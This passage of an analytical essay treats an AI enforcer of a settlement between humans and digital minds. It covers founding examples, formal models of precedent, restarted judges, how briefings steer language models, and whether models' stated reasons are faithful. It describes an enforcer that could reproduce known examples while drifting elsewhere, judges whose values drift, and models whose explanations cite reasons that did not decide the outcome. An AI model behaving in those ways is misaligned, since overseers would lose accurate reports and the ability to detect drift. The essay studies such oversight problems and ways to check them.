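A founding example is a case, real or invented, whose outcome the parties agree on before the settlement takes effect. Auditors can use one without a theory of meaning, by giving the enforcer the case file and checking whether it reaches the agreed outcome.

Suppose the parties agree that a mind paused for 30 days gets its share and that a mind paused for two years does not. If each ruling lengthens the longest accepted pause by a quarter, the fourteenth extension would bring the limit to 682 days, more than twenty times the original pause, without contradicting either example. The fifteenth would bring it to about 850 days and contradict the second example.

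More examples would narrow the gap, but the number of possible cases grows too quickly for anyone to negotiate them all. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant can combine in 1,024 ways, so a hundred examples would decide fewer than a tenth of the combinations. An enforcer can also match every example and still change the rule, as the judge did with Henderson and Bench-Capon's invented welfare benefit.

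Negotiators will agree most readily on easy cases, so examples are likely to be scarcest for hard cases, where the enforcer most needs them. It is worth pressing the parties to settle hard cases too, using examples that vary the state of the world as well as the claimant. If they had agreed on what a copy receives when there are forty copies and what it receives when there are forty billion, they would have settled in advance whether the state of the world counts among "the same facts".

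An enforcer that knows the examples could learn to reproduce their outcomes while drifting in all other cases. Keeping some examples secret would help, but both sides would have to trust whoever held them. The files would also become dated. Somebody will want to replace the description of an obsolete storage device with a modern one, for instance, and each such revision could change the substance of the case.

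### Restarting the original judge

The remaining candidate is a stored mind, which has no counterpart in human law. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes that an institution could store its goal as one or more minds, either human emulations or an AI system that has learned what the rules were supposed to achieve. For each unclear case, the institution would start a new copy of the stored mind, tell it the facts and ask for a decision.

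This judge could replace precedent as well as serve as the fixed point that rulings are compared with. It would decide whether the settlement covered a pause of 375 days without seeing an earlier ruling on 300 days, so a mistake in one case would not affect the next. However, claimants could not rely on earlier rulings, and a useful distinction that the judge drew in one case would be lost by the next. Similar claimants might also get different answers, though a vote among copies of the judge would reduce this variation. The vote would not remove a bias that the copies shared, but that bias would stay the same as it was at the founding.

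If the restarted judge decided every case, auditors could no longer use it as an independent check, because they would be comparing it with itself. It could also hardly do all the work because, as the essay accepts, an institution could not act competently if it constantly reset all its systems. The essay instead proposes giving less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time and more to relatively unchanged ones, which would supervise and repeatedly test the experienced systems.

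For a complex goal, the essay leans towards centralised interpretation, in which one source decides what the goal means, rather than having each supervisor form their own view of what the settlement requires. Supervisors then check only that other systems have a decent idea of what that source would say and are motivated to act on it. The institution can devote substantial resources to each interpretation, and a system that is unsure can ask. Centralising also avoids the conflicts that might arise if different parts of the institution developed slightly different values. The drawback is a single point of failure, which the essay would address by having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone applied the result. Drift is also harder for an auditor to notice, because a central source that drifts carries all the rulings with it and so doesn't produce the contradictions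 that appear when separate enforcers drift apart.

### Three signs that a better-informed judge has drifted

An AI judge restarted after a century has to learn about the world before it can rule, and this learning may change how it interprets the settlement. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs that distinguish such drift from a proper response to new facts.

One is open contradiction, where the original judge stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the informed judge now wants something incompatible with them. An example would be an original judge who insisted that copying must never push humans into destitution, and an informed judge who approves payments that do.

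The less-informed judge might also reject a short but accurate summary of what the informed judge wants, or of how it reasoned, confident that the informed judge has broken a rule the less-informed judge never wanted broken. The institution could use limited AI systems to search for summaries that provoke this reaction, or let the less-informed judge question the informed one at length.

The last is that the verdict depends on something the judges consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. To check for this, the institution would start many copies for an important decision and brief them with different summaries, in different orders. The copies could advise on how to brief further copies and then compare their views. According to the essay, this should remove much of the arbitrariness but perhaps not all.

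The summary test is the most useful of these and the hardest to apply, because a judge can reject a ruling out of ignorance. A judge that doesn't know there are forty billion copies may be appalled by a halved share until it learns the number. A fair summary must include the number, and probably what would happen to humans if every copy got a full share, but each added fact makes the less-informed judge more like the one it is supposed to check.

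According to the essay, if the copies can't agree, or the supervisors keep concluding that some piece of information has corrupted the judge, a sufficiently cautious institution could choose an imperfect but tolerable outcome and keep its systems away from that information. At the extreme, it could stop all research that might raise new questions. Humans and digital minds would lose a lot as a result, since they might never find out whether a stopped mind has interests.

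### How a briefing can steer the judge

Experiments on current language models suggest that a briefing could shift a judge's views. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political questions, had them read up to 80,000 words of political writing and asked again. The reading shifted the stated positions of Grok 4 by 27.2 per cent and those of GPT-OSS-120B by 6.7 per cent. When the models did their own research, no shift in stated positions exceeded 10.8 per cent. Ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions shifted GPT-5 by 54.7 per cent. A factual briefing may move a judge less than political writing does, but a judge that knows nothing of the past century will need a long briefing.

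Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, studied a situation closer to the enforcer's. They took 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed and gave 20 model set-ups the facts and an argument for each side. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on which set-up was judging. In a follow-up, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials.

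By the essay's third sign, those changes look like failures, but some of them are noise. Reversing the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer in 11 per cent of trials with the larger of two thinking budgets. Without any arguments, the model still gave its less common answer 8 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree up to 15 per cent of the time, so the changes could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With its larger budget, it gave its less common answer only 3 per cent of the time without arguments, but reversing the order changed its answer in 18 per cent of trials. The cases were hard by design, so these rates would probably be lower for routine claims, but hard cases are the ones that would go to a restarted judge.

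Whoever writes the briefing therefore has some power over the ruling. A briefing that calls stopped minds "dormant residents" may lead to a different ruling than one that calls them "archived files". Shuffling the order of the arguments would not reveal this bias if every version used the same phrase or left out the same fact. Each side could write its own briefing, but then the better advocate might win. As a partial check, the auditors could test the judge on the founding examples before and after the briefing. If the judge no longer reached the agreed outcomes on the same stated facts, they would know that the briefing had changed more than the judge's knowledge.

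A preserved judge can also become unavailable. Suttle and Lillis had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in their follow-up because Gemini 3 Pro, which they had tested earlier, was no longer available. The founders would have to keep the model, the software that runs it and compatible hardware without relying on a company that might retire any of them.

Restarting a judge may wrong the judge. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. It leaves open whether an institution that relied on such resets would be a moral catastrophe, noting that what harms an AI system may be very different from what harms a human, and that designers might be able to build systems that resetting does not hurt. A settlement between humans and digital minds could hardly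 leave that question open. If the judge is a digital mind, it may have entitlements of its own, and it would have a personal stake in deciding whether a mind that has been started and stopped a thousand times is one continuing person.

### The founders' mistakes

A fixed reference point preserves whatever the founders got wrong. Suppose they agreed on an example that denies copies any share because they believed copies had no experiences. If later research showed that copies do have experiences, an enforcer that began to give them a share would look worse in every audit. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. Its methods would also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would welcome.

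Measuring a change, however, is separate from deciding whether to reverse it. Constitutional theorists already make this distinction. Solum distinguishes the claim that a text's meaning became fixed when people adopted it from the claim that officials ought to obey that meaning, and observes that someone could accept the first and deny the second. *The Constraint Principle* (Solum, 2019) supports obedience with separate arguments about the rule of law and legitimacy. An auditor could likewise report that payments to copies have moved forty points from the founding examples without saying that they should move back.

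The separation will be harder to maintain in practice, because people who lose from a change will cite the auditor's figure as proof that the enforcer cheated them. Leaving changes unmeasured would be worse for everyone, including them, because people can't approve a change that hasn't been measured. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An institution could hardly stay stable in this way without some means of noticing changes from other sources. Who should decide whether to keep a change is a question about organising audits. If the parties do keep one, the auditors should record it beside the original reference point and leave the original in place. Replacing the original each time would bring back the moving baseline, and the parties would approve each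 step without a record of the total change.

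## Choosing how strictly past rulings bind

A fixed reference point lets auditors see drift that has already happened. Binding precedent is supposed to act earlier, by ruling out some decisions while the enforcer is still considering the case. How many it rules out depends on whether the binding part of a past ruling is the rule the enforcer announced, only the outcome on those facts, or the weight the enforcer gave to its reason. Legal philosophers and computer scientists have built a formal model of each, and the models give different results in a large share of cases.

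They all describe a case as a set of factors, which are facts that each favor one side. Five factors are enough to describe claims to the invented yearly share for every continuing person.

| Label | Fact about the claimant | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Shares memories with a person already enrolled for payments | For |
| p2 | Has a maintained backup | For |
| p3 | Answers separately for its own debts and offences | For |
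| c1 | Began as a copy | Against |
| c2 | Went through a long pause | Against |

The case of a copy that shares an enrolled person's memories is {p1, c1}. X is the set of facts in a decided case, and R is the stated reason, a set of factors in X that favour the winner. W(X) is the set of all factors in X that favour the winner, and L(X) is the set of all those that favour the loser. A ⊆ B means that B contains everything in A.

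### Rules, results and reasons

In the rule model, the enforcer lays down a rule each time it decides a case: whenever the factors in R are present, the same side wins. A new case Y must go the same way if

R ⊆ Y.

The strict version allows no exceptions short of overruling, and its rules soon conflict. If the enforcer grants one claim because of factor p1 and refuses another because of factor c2, a claimant with both factors falls under two rules that give opposite answers. Courts avoid such conflicts by distinguishing the new case from earlier ones. Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, finds this practice hard to reconcile with orthodox accounts of how rules work.

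A milder version lets a later decision-maker narrow the rule under two conditions set out by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The change may only add restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still give the same outcome in the case that produced the original rule and in any case that relied on it. Suppose the enforcer granted {p1, c1} because of p1. It could later add "unless the claimant went through a long pause", but not "provided that the claimant answers for its own debts", because the first claimant didn't answer for its own debts and would have lost.

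The result model disregards R and compares only the facts. In the version by the philosopher John Horty, Y must go the same way if it is at least as strong for the winning side as X was:

W(X) ⊆ W(Y) and L(Y) ⊆ L(X).

This means the new case has everything that helped the winner in the old case, and nothing against the winner that the old case lacked. Mullins (2026) connects this with the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. Goodhart tied a precedent's authority to its material facts and outcome, and gave little importance to the court's wording.

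The reason model starts from Lamond's proposal that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, developed a precise version. Each ruling ranks sets of factors. If U is a set of factors for the losing side and V is a set for the winning side, then

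U < V whenever U ⊆ L(X) and R ⊆ V.

So the stated reason outweighs anything that the loser could point to in that case, and so does any larger set of factors that includes the reason. The enforcer may make a new ruling only if the ranking stays consistent, which means that it never puts U below V and also V below U. For a single earlier ruling, this comes to a simple test. Y must go the same way if

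R ⊆ Y and L(Y) ⊆ L(X).

Horty and Bench-Capon had mainly judge-made law in mind, but they expect the model to also work for precedents that interpret a statute or constitution, which is closer to the enforcer's job. The model permits the same decisions as the milder rule model with Raz's two conditions.

Mullins illustrates the reason model with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, but the court rules for the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. This ruling ranks the risk above the restraint. Another passenger then wants to bring an assistance dog that is also restrained and also a risk. The restraint alone can't justify a ruling for her, but the court can still rule in her favor because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor that was absent from the crocodile case.

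To compare how many cases a ruling binds under each model, suppose five possible factors favor a claim and five weigh against it, which gives 1,024 combinations. The enforcer grants a claim with three factors for it and two against, and cites only one factor as its reason.

| Model | The enforcer must grant a new claim if it has | Combinations that the ruling settles |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | The cited factor | 512 |
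| Reason | The cited factor, and no opposing factor that the old claim lacked | 64 |
| Result | All three of the old claim's favourable factors, and no opposing factor that the old claim lacked | 16 |

These figures show how much depends on the choice of model, but not how many actual claims a ruling would settle, because some combinations will come up far more often than others. Under the reason model, the enforcer also controls how far its rulings reach by choosing which factors to cite. If it had cited all three favourable factors, the ruling would have settled only 16 combinations, as in the result model.

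### Two copies and a long pause

Suppose the first ruling grants {p1, c1} because of p1. The claimant began as a copy, but it shares the memories of an enrolled person, and the enforcer considers that enough. The ruling establishes that {c1} < {p1}. It also establishes that {c1} < {p1, p3}, because that set still includes p1, the stated reason.

The next claimant is {p1, p3, c1}, a copy that also answers for its own debts. The only possible reason to refuse is c1, but refusing for that reason would establish that {p1} < {c1}, which contradicts the first ruling. The enforcer must therefore grant the claim under all three models.

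A third claimant, {p1, c1, c2}, is a copy that went through a long pause. The enforcer still can't refuse because of c1 alone. But it can refuse because of c2, or because of c1 and c2 together, since no ruling has compared shared memory with a long pause. Under the strict rule model, it would have to grant the claim.

Under the reason model, the enforcer may distinguish here but doesn't have to. If it grants the third claim because of p1, it establishes that {c1, c2} < {p1}, which means shared memory now outweighs two opposing factors together. Horty and Bench-Capon note that following a precedent can change the law just as distinguishing can. An enforcer that always followed precedent could, without ever contradicting itself, let shared memory outweigh one new opposing factor after another until nothing counted against it.

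Separate rulings bind the enforcer less than a combined one. If it had found in one case that p1 outweighs c1, and in another that p1 outweighs c2, it could still decide that c1 and c2 together outweigh p1. Horty and Bench-Capon count this as an advantage over Lamond's account. As they read it, that account lists individual facts that failed to defeat a reason, and such a list can't easily show that a combination is still undecided.

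### How the order of cases decides the outcome

Suppose two panels of the enforcer disagree. The generous panel thinks shared memory outweighs origin as a copy. The strict panel thinks origin as a copy outweighs shared memory and separate accountability together. The generous panel is due to hear {p1, c1}, and the strict panel {p1, p3, c1}.

If the generous panel sits first, it grants its claim because of p1, and the strict panel must then grant the other claim. If the strict panel sits first, it refuses {p1, p3, c1} because of c1, which establishes that {p1} < {c1}, and the generous panel must then refuse {p1, c1}. The order in which the panels sit therefore determines whether both claimants win or both lose, even though the text, the panels and the claimants are the same.

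| First ruling | Effect on the other claim |
|---|---|
| Grants {p1, c1} because of p1 | The enforcer must grant {p1, p3, c1} |
| Refuses {p1, c1} because of c1 | The enforcer may grant or refuse {p1, p3, c1} |
| Refuses {p1, p3, c1} because of c1 | The enforcer must refuse {p1, c1} |
| Grants {p1, p3, c1} because of p1 | The enforcer must grant {p1, c1} |
| Grants {p1, p3, c1} because of p1 and p3 | The enforcer may grant or refuse {p1, c1} |

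A ruling binds the most later cases when the losing side had a strong case. An organisation that represents copies would therefore want the weakest claim it could win to be heard first, while an organisation trying to protect the public budget would want a strong claim refused early. If either could choose the order of hearings, it could shape the meaning of "continuing" without persuading anyone. Drawing the order by lot would prevent this, though the outcome would still depend on luck.

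The same thing can happen with a single enforcer whose decisions are noisy. If it would grant {p1, c1} in 60 out of 100 independent decisions, the first decision to take effect has a 40 per cent chance of being a refusal. Precedent then makes later cases consistent by repeating a ruling that may have been an accident. The designers could instead take 101 independent decisions on each new question and make only the majority decision binding. The majority would grant this claim about 98 per cent of the time, so the first ruling would be repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

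### What a founding refusal can stop

Pauses vary in length, which a factor that is only present or absent doesn't capture. The natural extension is to treat a longer pause as at least as strong a ground for refusal as a shorter one. Suppose two founding examples bind the enforcer: a mind that paused for 30 days is continuing, and one that paused for 400 days is not.

In the earlier chain of 25 per cent extensions, the eleventh raises the limit to 349 days, and the next claimant paused for 437. If that claimant is otherwise like the one in the 400-day example, the enforcer must refuse, however small the step from 349 days seems. This is the clearest way binding precedent can counter drift.

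Between the two examples, though, precedent can hold a loose limit in place as well as a strict one, because each grant along the way binds too. An enforcer that came to think 60 days was the right limit could no longer adopt it, because it would have to grant every similar claim up to 349 days. If it had refused a 60-day claim at the start, that refusal would have held the limit just as firmly.

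The founding refusal is also easy to get around. Suppose a mind paused for 500 days has a maintained backup, while the mind in the 400-day example had none. The enforcer may grant the claim because of the backup (p2), since no ruling has ranked a long pause above a backup. It must then grant similar claims from any mind that has a backup and paused for up to 500 days. If nearly every mind has a backup, the 400-day refusal will hardly ever apply, although no ruling contradicts it, and nothing will stop a new chain that starts from 500 days.

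The parties could have prevented this by giving the mind in the 400-day example a backup and refusing its claim anyway. That would have ranked the long pause above the backup, and the enforcer would have had to refuse the 500-day claim. A founding refusal is generally hardest to distinguish when the claimant had a great deal in its favour, and a founding grant when the claimant had a great deal against it. The file should also record which factors were absent. If it doesn't mention a backup, a later enforcer could assume there was none and distinguish the example on that ground. Mullins reports good arguments that whether silence means absence must be judged separately for each factor.

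Another option is to give the enforcer a closed list of factors it may use to distinguish a new case from an example. This would limit the ways it could avoid following the example, but if a settlement lasts for centuries, important facts will come up that nobody listed.

Even a closed list of factors leaves room for drift, because all three models apply only after someone has decided which factors are present. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely refer to factors explicitly, and that whether the facts count as one factor or several depends on the analyst. Suppose the enforcer at first finds shared memory only when a copy retains 90 per cent of the original's memories, and decades later accepts 40 per cent. Its rulings would change a great deal even though its ranking of factors stayed consistent. The founders would need examples of both what counts as shared memory and what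 shared memory outweighs.

### Rereading an old ruling's reason

An enforcer that can't find a new factor in the present case may look for one in the old case. Suppose it granted {p1, p3, c1} because of p1, and now faces {p1, c1}. The reason model requires a grant. But the enforcer could declare that the earlier claimant won because it both shared memories (p1) and answered for its own debts (p3). The new claimant lacks p3, so the reinterpreted ruling would no longer cover it.

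Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and shows that courts do it. Under an old English doctrine called common employment, employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by rereading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

In formal terms, the later court replaces the reason R with a larger set of factors that were also present in the old case and favoured the same side. The definition lets it do this repeatedly. Mullins proves that if a court enlarges every reason as far as the facts allow, the reason model requires the same outcomes as the result model. The ruling that settled 64 combinations in the earlier comparison would then settle only 16. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to restrain an enforcer through its stated reasons, because those reasons stop binding once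 the enforcer chooses to reread them.

One response is to treat the practice as a form of distinguishing. The court could count the absence of p3 as a factor against the claimant, and the old case would lack that factor. Mullins doubts that this works in general, because the absence of a factor that favours one side doesn't always favour the other. For example, bribing a rival's employee counts against someone accused of stealing trade secrets, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in their favour.

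Horty classes rereading an earlier ruling's reason as a form of overruling. Mullins largely agrees but calls it constrained overruling, because the court can't change the old outcome, rely on a fact that the old case lacked, or create a contradiction between rulings. He says that rereading removes part of the ranking, whereas distinguishing adds to it. He suggests that rereading may belong only to courts that can also overrule. For the enforcer, this would mean that the copies hearing ordinary claims could distinguish an earlier ruling but not reread its reason.

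Repeated use makes a reason harder to reread. Suppose the enforcer has granted both {p1, p3, c1} and {p1, p2, c1} because of p1. Mullins considers requiring a court to reread related cases together, meaning cases that share a reason and at least one opposing factor. Under this requirement, the enforcer could not add p3 to the reason, because the second claimant lacked it, or p2, because the first claimant lacked it. It would have to leave p1 as the whole reason in both cases.

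Mullins is inclined to see this as a matter of coherence rather than a formal limit, so a court that reread only one of the cases would look opportunistic but wouldn't break a rule. He worries that a formal limit would give reasons force beyond the facts of the cases that used them. The parties to a settlement might want reasons to have that force. They could write the requirement into the enforcer's procedure and have a separate program check compliance, because the prospect of looking opportunistic may not restrain an AI system as it restrains a judge.

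### When past rulings already conflict

The original reason model assumes that the case base starts out consistent. An enforcer that runs as many copies could break that assumption within hours if one copy grants {p1, c1} because of p1 and another refuses an identical claim because of c1. The model would then permit no further rulings, because the ranking would contain a contradiction whatever the enforcer did next.

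Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, examines a repair that Horty had suggested. The enforcer may make any ruling that adds no new contradiction. If Γ is the case base and inc(Γ) is the set of pairs that it ranks both ways, the enforcer may add a ruling *r* when

inc(Γ ∪ {*r*}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Canavotto proves that at least one ruling always satisfies this condition and that the case base never requires opposite outcomes in the same case.

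For example, after the two conflicting rulings on {p1, c1}, the enforcer may decide a third identical claim either way, because the contradiction between p1 and c1 already exists. But it must still grant {p1, p3, c1}. Refusing would create a new contradiction by ranking {p1, p3} below {c1}, since the earlier grant ranks {p1, p3} above {c1}. By the same reasoning in reverse, the enforcer must refuse {p1, c1, c2}. So the conflict removes the constraint on identical claims but not on clearly stronger or weaker ones.

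Canavotto's shortcut compares the proposed ruling with past rulings instead of testing every possible pair of reasons. With 5,000 past rulings for each side, it needs at most 15,000 comparisons. Testing every pair would be infeasible, because 20 factors on each side produce more than a trillion pairs.

Where both outcomes remain possible, Canavotto suggests counting how many past rulings contradict each decision and how many support it. One decision is better than its rival if fewer rulings contradict it and at least as many support it. This is sensible for a modest body of human case law, but it could be dangerous for an enforcer that decides thousands of claims. Once the enforcer began to favour a new reading, its own rulings would quickly make that reading the better supported one.

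Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, use the date of a decision and the rank of the court. They first remove precedents that have no binding force, including decisions by courts without authority over the present one, overruled decisions, and decisions made *per incuriam*, which means in ignorance of a binding precedent. They also treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the court in one could not have known about the other. The enforcer's copies would need a much shorter interval, or would have to share each ruling before it took effect.

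*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises a common-law principle under which, when precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Preferring recent decisions suits a legal system meant to develop, but in a settlement meant to stay fixed it would make the enforcer drift faster, because the newest reading would win every conflict. The parties could instead let the older of two equally ranked rulings prevail. They could also treat the founding examples as decisions of a highest court that no longer sits, so that no later panel would have the rank to overrule them.

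### When an early ruling was wrong

Strict binding multiplies the effect of early rulings, good or bad. Suppose the enforcer wrongly refuses {p1, p3, c1} because of c1. With five factors on each side, the reason model would extend the mistake to 64 combinations of facts, and the strict rule model would extend it to 512. A correct ruling would protect the same number of combinations under each model.

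Whether binding is worthwhile depends on how the enforcer's reliability changes. If the same question will come up in 1,000 claims and each fresh decision has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, deciding every claim afresh will produce about 100 errors. If the first decision binds the rest, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all are. The average is 100 errors either way, but binding puts the whole risk on one group, such as copies.

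Now suppose the enforcer drifts, and its chance of error in a fresh decision rises evenly from 10 to 50 per cent over the 1,000 claims. Fresh decisions would produce about 300 errors, while binding would still produce 100 on average. If the enforcer learns instead, and the chance falls evenly from 10 to 2 per cent, fresh decisions would produce only about 60. Strict binding therefore helps when early rulings are more faithful to the settlement than later ones would be, and does harm when the early rulings come from inexperience.

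Loose binding also causes problems when a ruling was wrong. An enforcer that can't openly reject a mistake will avoid applying it by distinguishing later cases, as American courts did with soap and dog food. Claimants whose facts match the old case exactly will keep losing, and everyone else will have to work out which distinctions matter. People also come to depend on rulings. If the enforcer mistakenly grants every copy a full share, people may make thousands of copies before anyone corrects the ruling, and those copies will need the income.

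The enforcer's knowledge of copying and storage should improve over time, but it has no obvious reason to understand the parties' bargain better in its fortieth year than in its first, and drift could make its understanding worse. This suggests binding it tightly to its past ranking of factors and more loosely to its past factual beliefs. For example, if it refuses shares to copies because scientists think that copies have no experiences, it could state that belief in the ruling, which would lapse if the belief proved false. But the enforcer could then try to escape a precedent by claiming to have discovered new facts, so both parties would need to confirm the discovery before the ruling lapsed.

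## Recording and publishing reasons

A ruling can bind later ones only to the extent that it is recorded. If the enforcer records only the outcome, a later panel can't tell which facts mattered, and an auditor can't tell what the enforcer has committed itself to. The designers must therefore decide what every ruling must contain and who may read it. They also need a way to check whether the stated reason influenced the decision.

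### What a ruling has to contain

Researchers testing whether language models can draft judgments have defined what counts as a proper justification. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese court judgments, defines it as the court's analysis of why a conclusion follows from the facts, the disputed issues and the law. A fact, a citation or a statement of who won doesn't count on its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, where drafts also had to show how the facts met or failed each legal condition and discuss both parties' positions. The models tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions, and restricting them to provisions and facts extracted beforehand reduced that risk. An enforcer has one unchanging text and a numbered list of rulings, so a simple program could check that everything it cites exists.

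An enforcer's rulings need more detail than that, because later panels will compare them factor by factor. Here is an invented ruling on a copied mind.

| Entry | Ruling 212 |
|---|---|
| Text relied on | "Every continuing person, human or digital, receives one basic share of public income each year." The parties dispute the word "continuing". |
| Facts found | The claimant began on 30 June as an exact copy of an enrolled digital mind and has run without a break since. Creditors can sue it without suing the original. It has no backup. The original has received this year's share. |
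| Factors for the claim | It shares memories with an enrolled person. It answers separately for its own debts and offences. |
| Factors against | It began as a copy. |
| Factors absent | Maintained backup, long pause. |
| Precedents | Follows Ruling 96: a mind answers separately if creditors can sue it alone. Distinguishes Ruling 140, which refused a copy whose original was liable for its debts. |
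| Beliefs relied on | At present numbers, full shares for copies leave everyone else's share intact. |
| Decisive reason | Answering separately for debts and offences outweighs origin as a copy. |
| What would change the outcome | If the original were liable for the claimant's debts and offences, the claim would fail. |
| Outcome | One full share. |

In the labels used earlier, this claimant is {p1, p3, c1}. In Ruling 140, the enforcer refused {p1, c1} because of c1, so shared memories (p1) alone can't outweigh origin as a copy (c1). Ruling 212 adds that separate accountability (p3) can outweigh it. As long as the recorded belief about the number of copies holds, the enforcer must now grant any claim that includes p3 and has nothing against it except c1. If copies later multiply into the billions, both sides can look up what the enforcer had assumed about how many there were.

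The factors need exact definitions. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example from trade secrets law, where one factor is that somebody could work out the secret by taking the product apart and another is that the defendant did so. Similarly, if the enforcer recorded only "debts", an auditor reading the file decades later wouldn't know whether the copy was liable for its debts or had merely paid some.

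### Why the enforcer should give reasons at all

Schauer argued in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If the enforcer grants this copy a share without giving a reason, it decides only that claim. If it adds "because the claimant answers for its own debts", it also takes a position on every other claimant that does. On Schauer's account, giving a reason creates a commitment to decide those cases the same way, though a strong enough consideration can override it. A jury makes no such commitment because it gives no reasons.

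This commitment doesn't depend on how the enforcer reached its decision. Later panels could hold the enforcer to its reason even if it settled on the outcome first and found the reason afterwards, as human judges may often do.

Reasons also let losing parties challenge a ruling. *Strong version of the rule of law*, a chapter on law and equality, holds that officials who treat people differently must have public reasons. The copy that lost in Ruling 140 could use Ruling 212 to see which difference mattered, and perhaps to show that the enforcer got the facts wrong.

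European law already gives people a version of this right against automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet, which had automatically assessed a customer's credit, must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The explanation has to address the individual case, including how different data might have affected the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must also explain any discrepancy between the actual result and the one it reported, because the customer needs to understand the decision to contest it. An enforcer under the same duty would have to include something like the entry on what would change the outcome.

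Auditors also need that entry most, because it is a prediction that an otherwise identical claimant would lose if its original were liable for the copy's debts and offences. For an audit, unlike for commitment, it matters a great deal whether the stated reason produced the outcome. If it didn't, the prediction may fail, and the auditor will be checking a reason that the enforcer never used.

Some lawyers doubt that an AI system can give reasons in the required sense. *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend. In his view, statistical systems produce correlations, not reasons. Requiring a human author would be hard to defend in a settlement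 where humans are one of the two parties. The claim about correlations deserves more attention and is partly testable, because researchers can check whether a model's decisions depend on the reasons it gives.

### Whether the stated reason produced the outcome

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a working definition of a faithful explanation. Researchers change one factor in the input, and the explanation is faithful if it mentions the change exactly when the change altered the decision. For example, suppose a model judges that Jordan was generous to stay late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" reverses the judgement, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

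*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite factors that had no influence, from incomplete ones, which omit factors that did have influence. The explanation for Ruling 212 would be unsound if liability for debts had made no difference, and incomplete if the fame of the claimant's lawyer had also swayed the enforcer.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran the experiment closest to the enforcer's work and found a wide gap between citing an authority and depending on it. They asked seven open models legal questions, told the models to name the authority they relied on, and then substituted a different authority while keeping the facts the same. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, and the question changes from whether this breached the right to private life to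 whether it breached the ban on torture.

The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 per cent of answers. But in European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the substitution changed the verdict only 30 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the court. When the researchers only reworded the question, which they tried on one set of human rights cases, the verdict changed 14 to 23 per cent of the time.

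These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because two authorities can properly lead to the same verdict. The contract questions are a fairer test, since the researchers could identify twelve whose correct answers differed. On those twelve, the models changed their verdicts 50 to 67 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes, as the models got only 58 to 77 per cent of the contract questions right. The lowest figures in the study, 0 to 22 per cent, came from replacing a cited precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. That is arguably how a good judge should behave, because a precedent's name shouldn't matter when its content is still on the page.

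Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied factors rather than authorities. They had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them, and name the attribute that had mattered most. A statistical model fitted to the choices predicted 80 per cent of choices on new problems, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the language models named matched the most influential one in the statistical model only 61 per cent of the time. For 314 of the mismatches, the researchers deleted one attribute and asked again. The choice changed in 59 per cent of cases when they deleted the statistically influential attribute, and in 36 per cent when they deleted the one the language model had named.

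The mismatches were most common in close decisions. When the two leading attributes had similar influence, the named attribute was wrong 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when one attribute clearly dominated. This is a problem for precedent because later panels will most want to rely on the reasons given in close cases.

There is better news in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next, which is close to what an auditor wants from it. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged such questions as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted their answers on 7,000 similar cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

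gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

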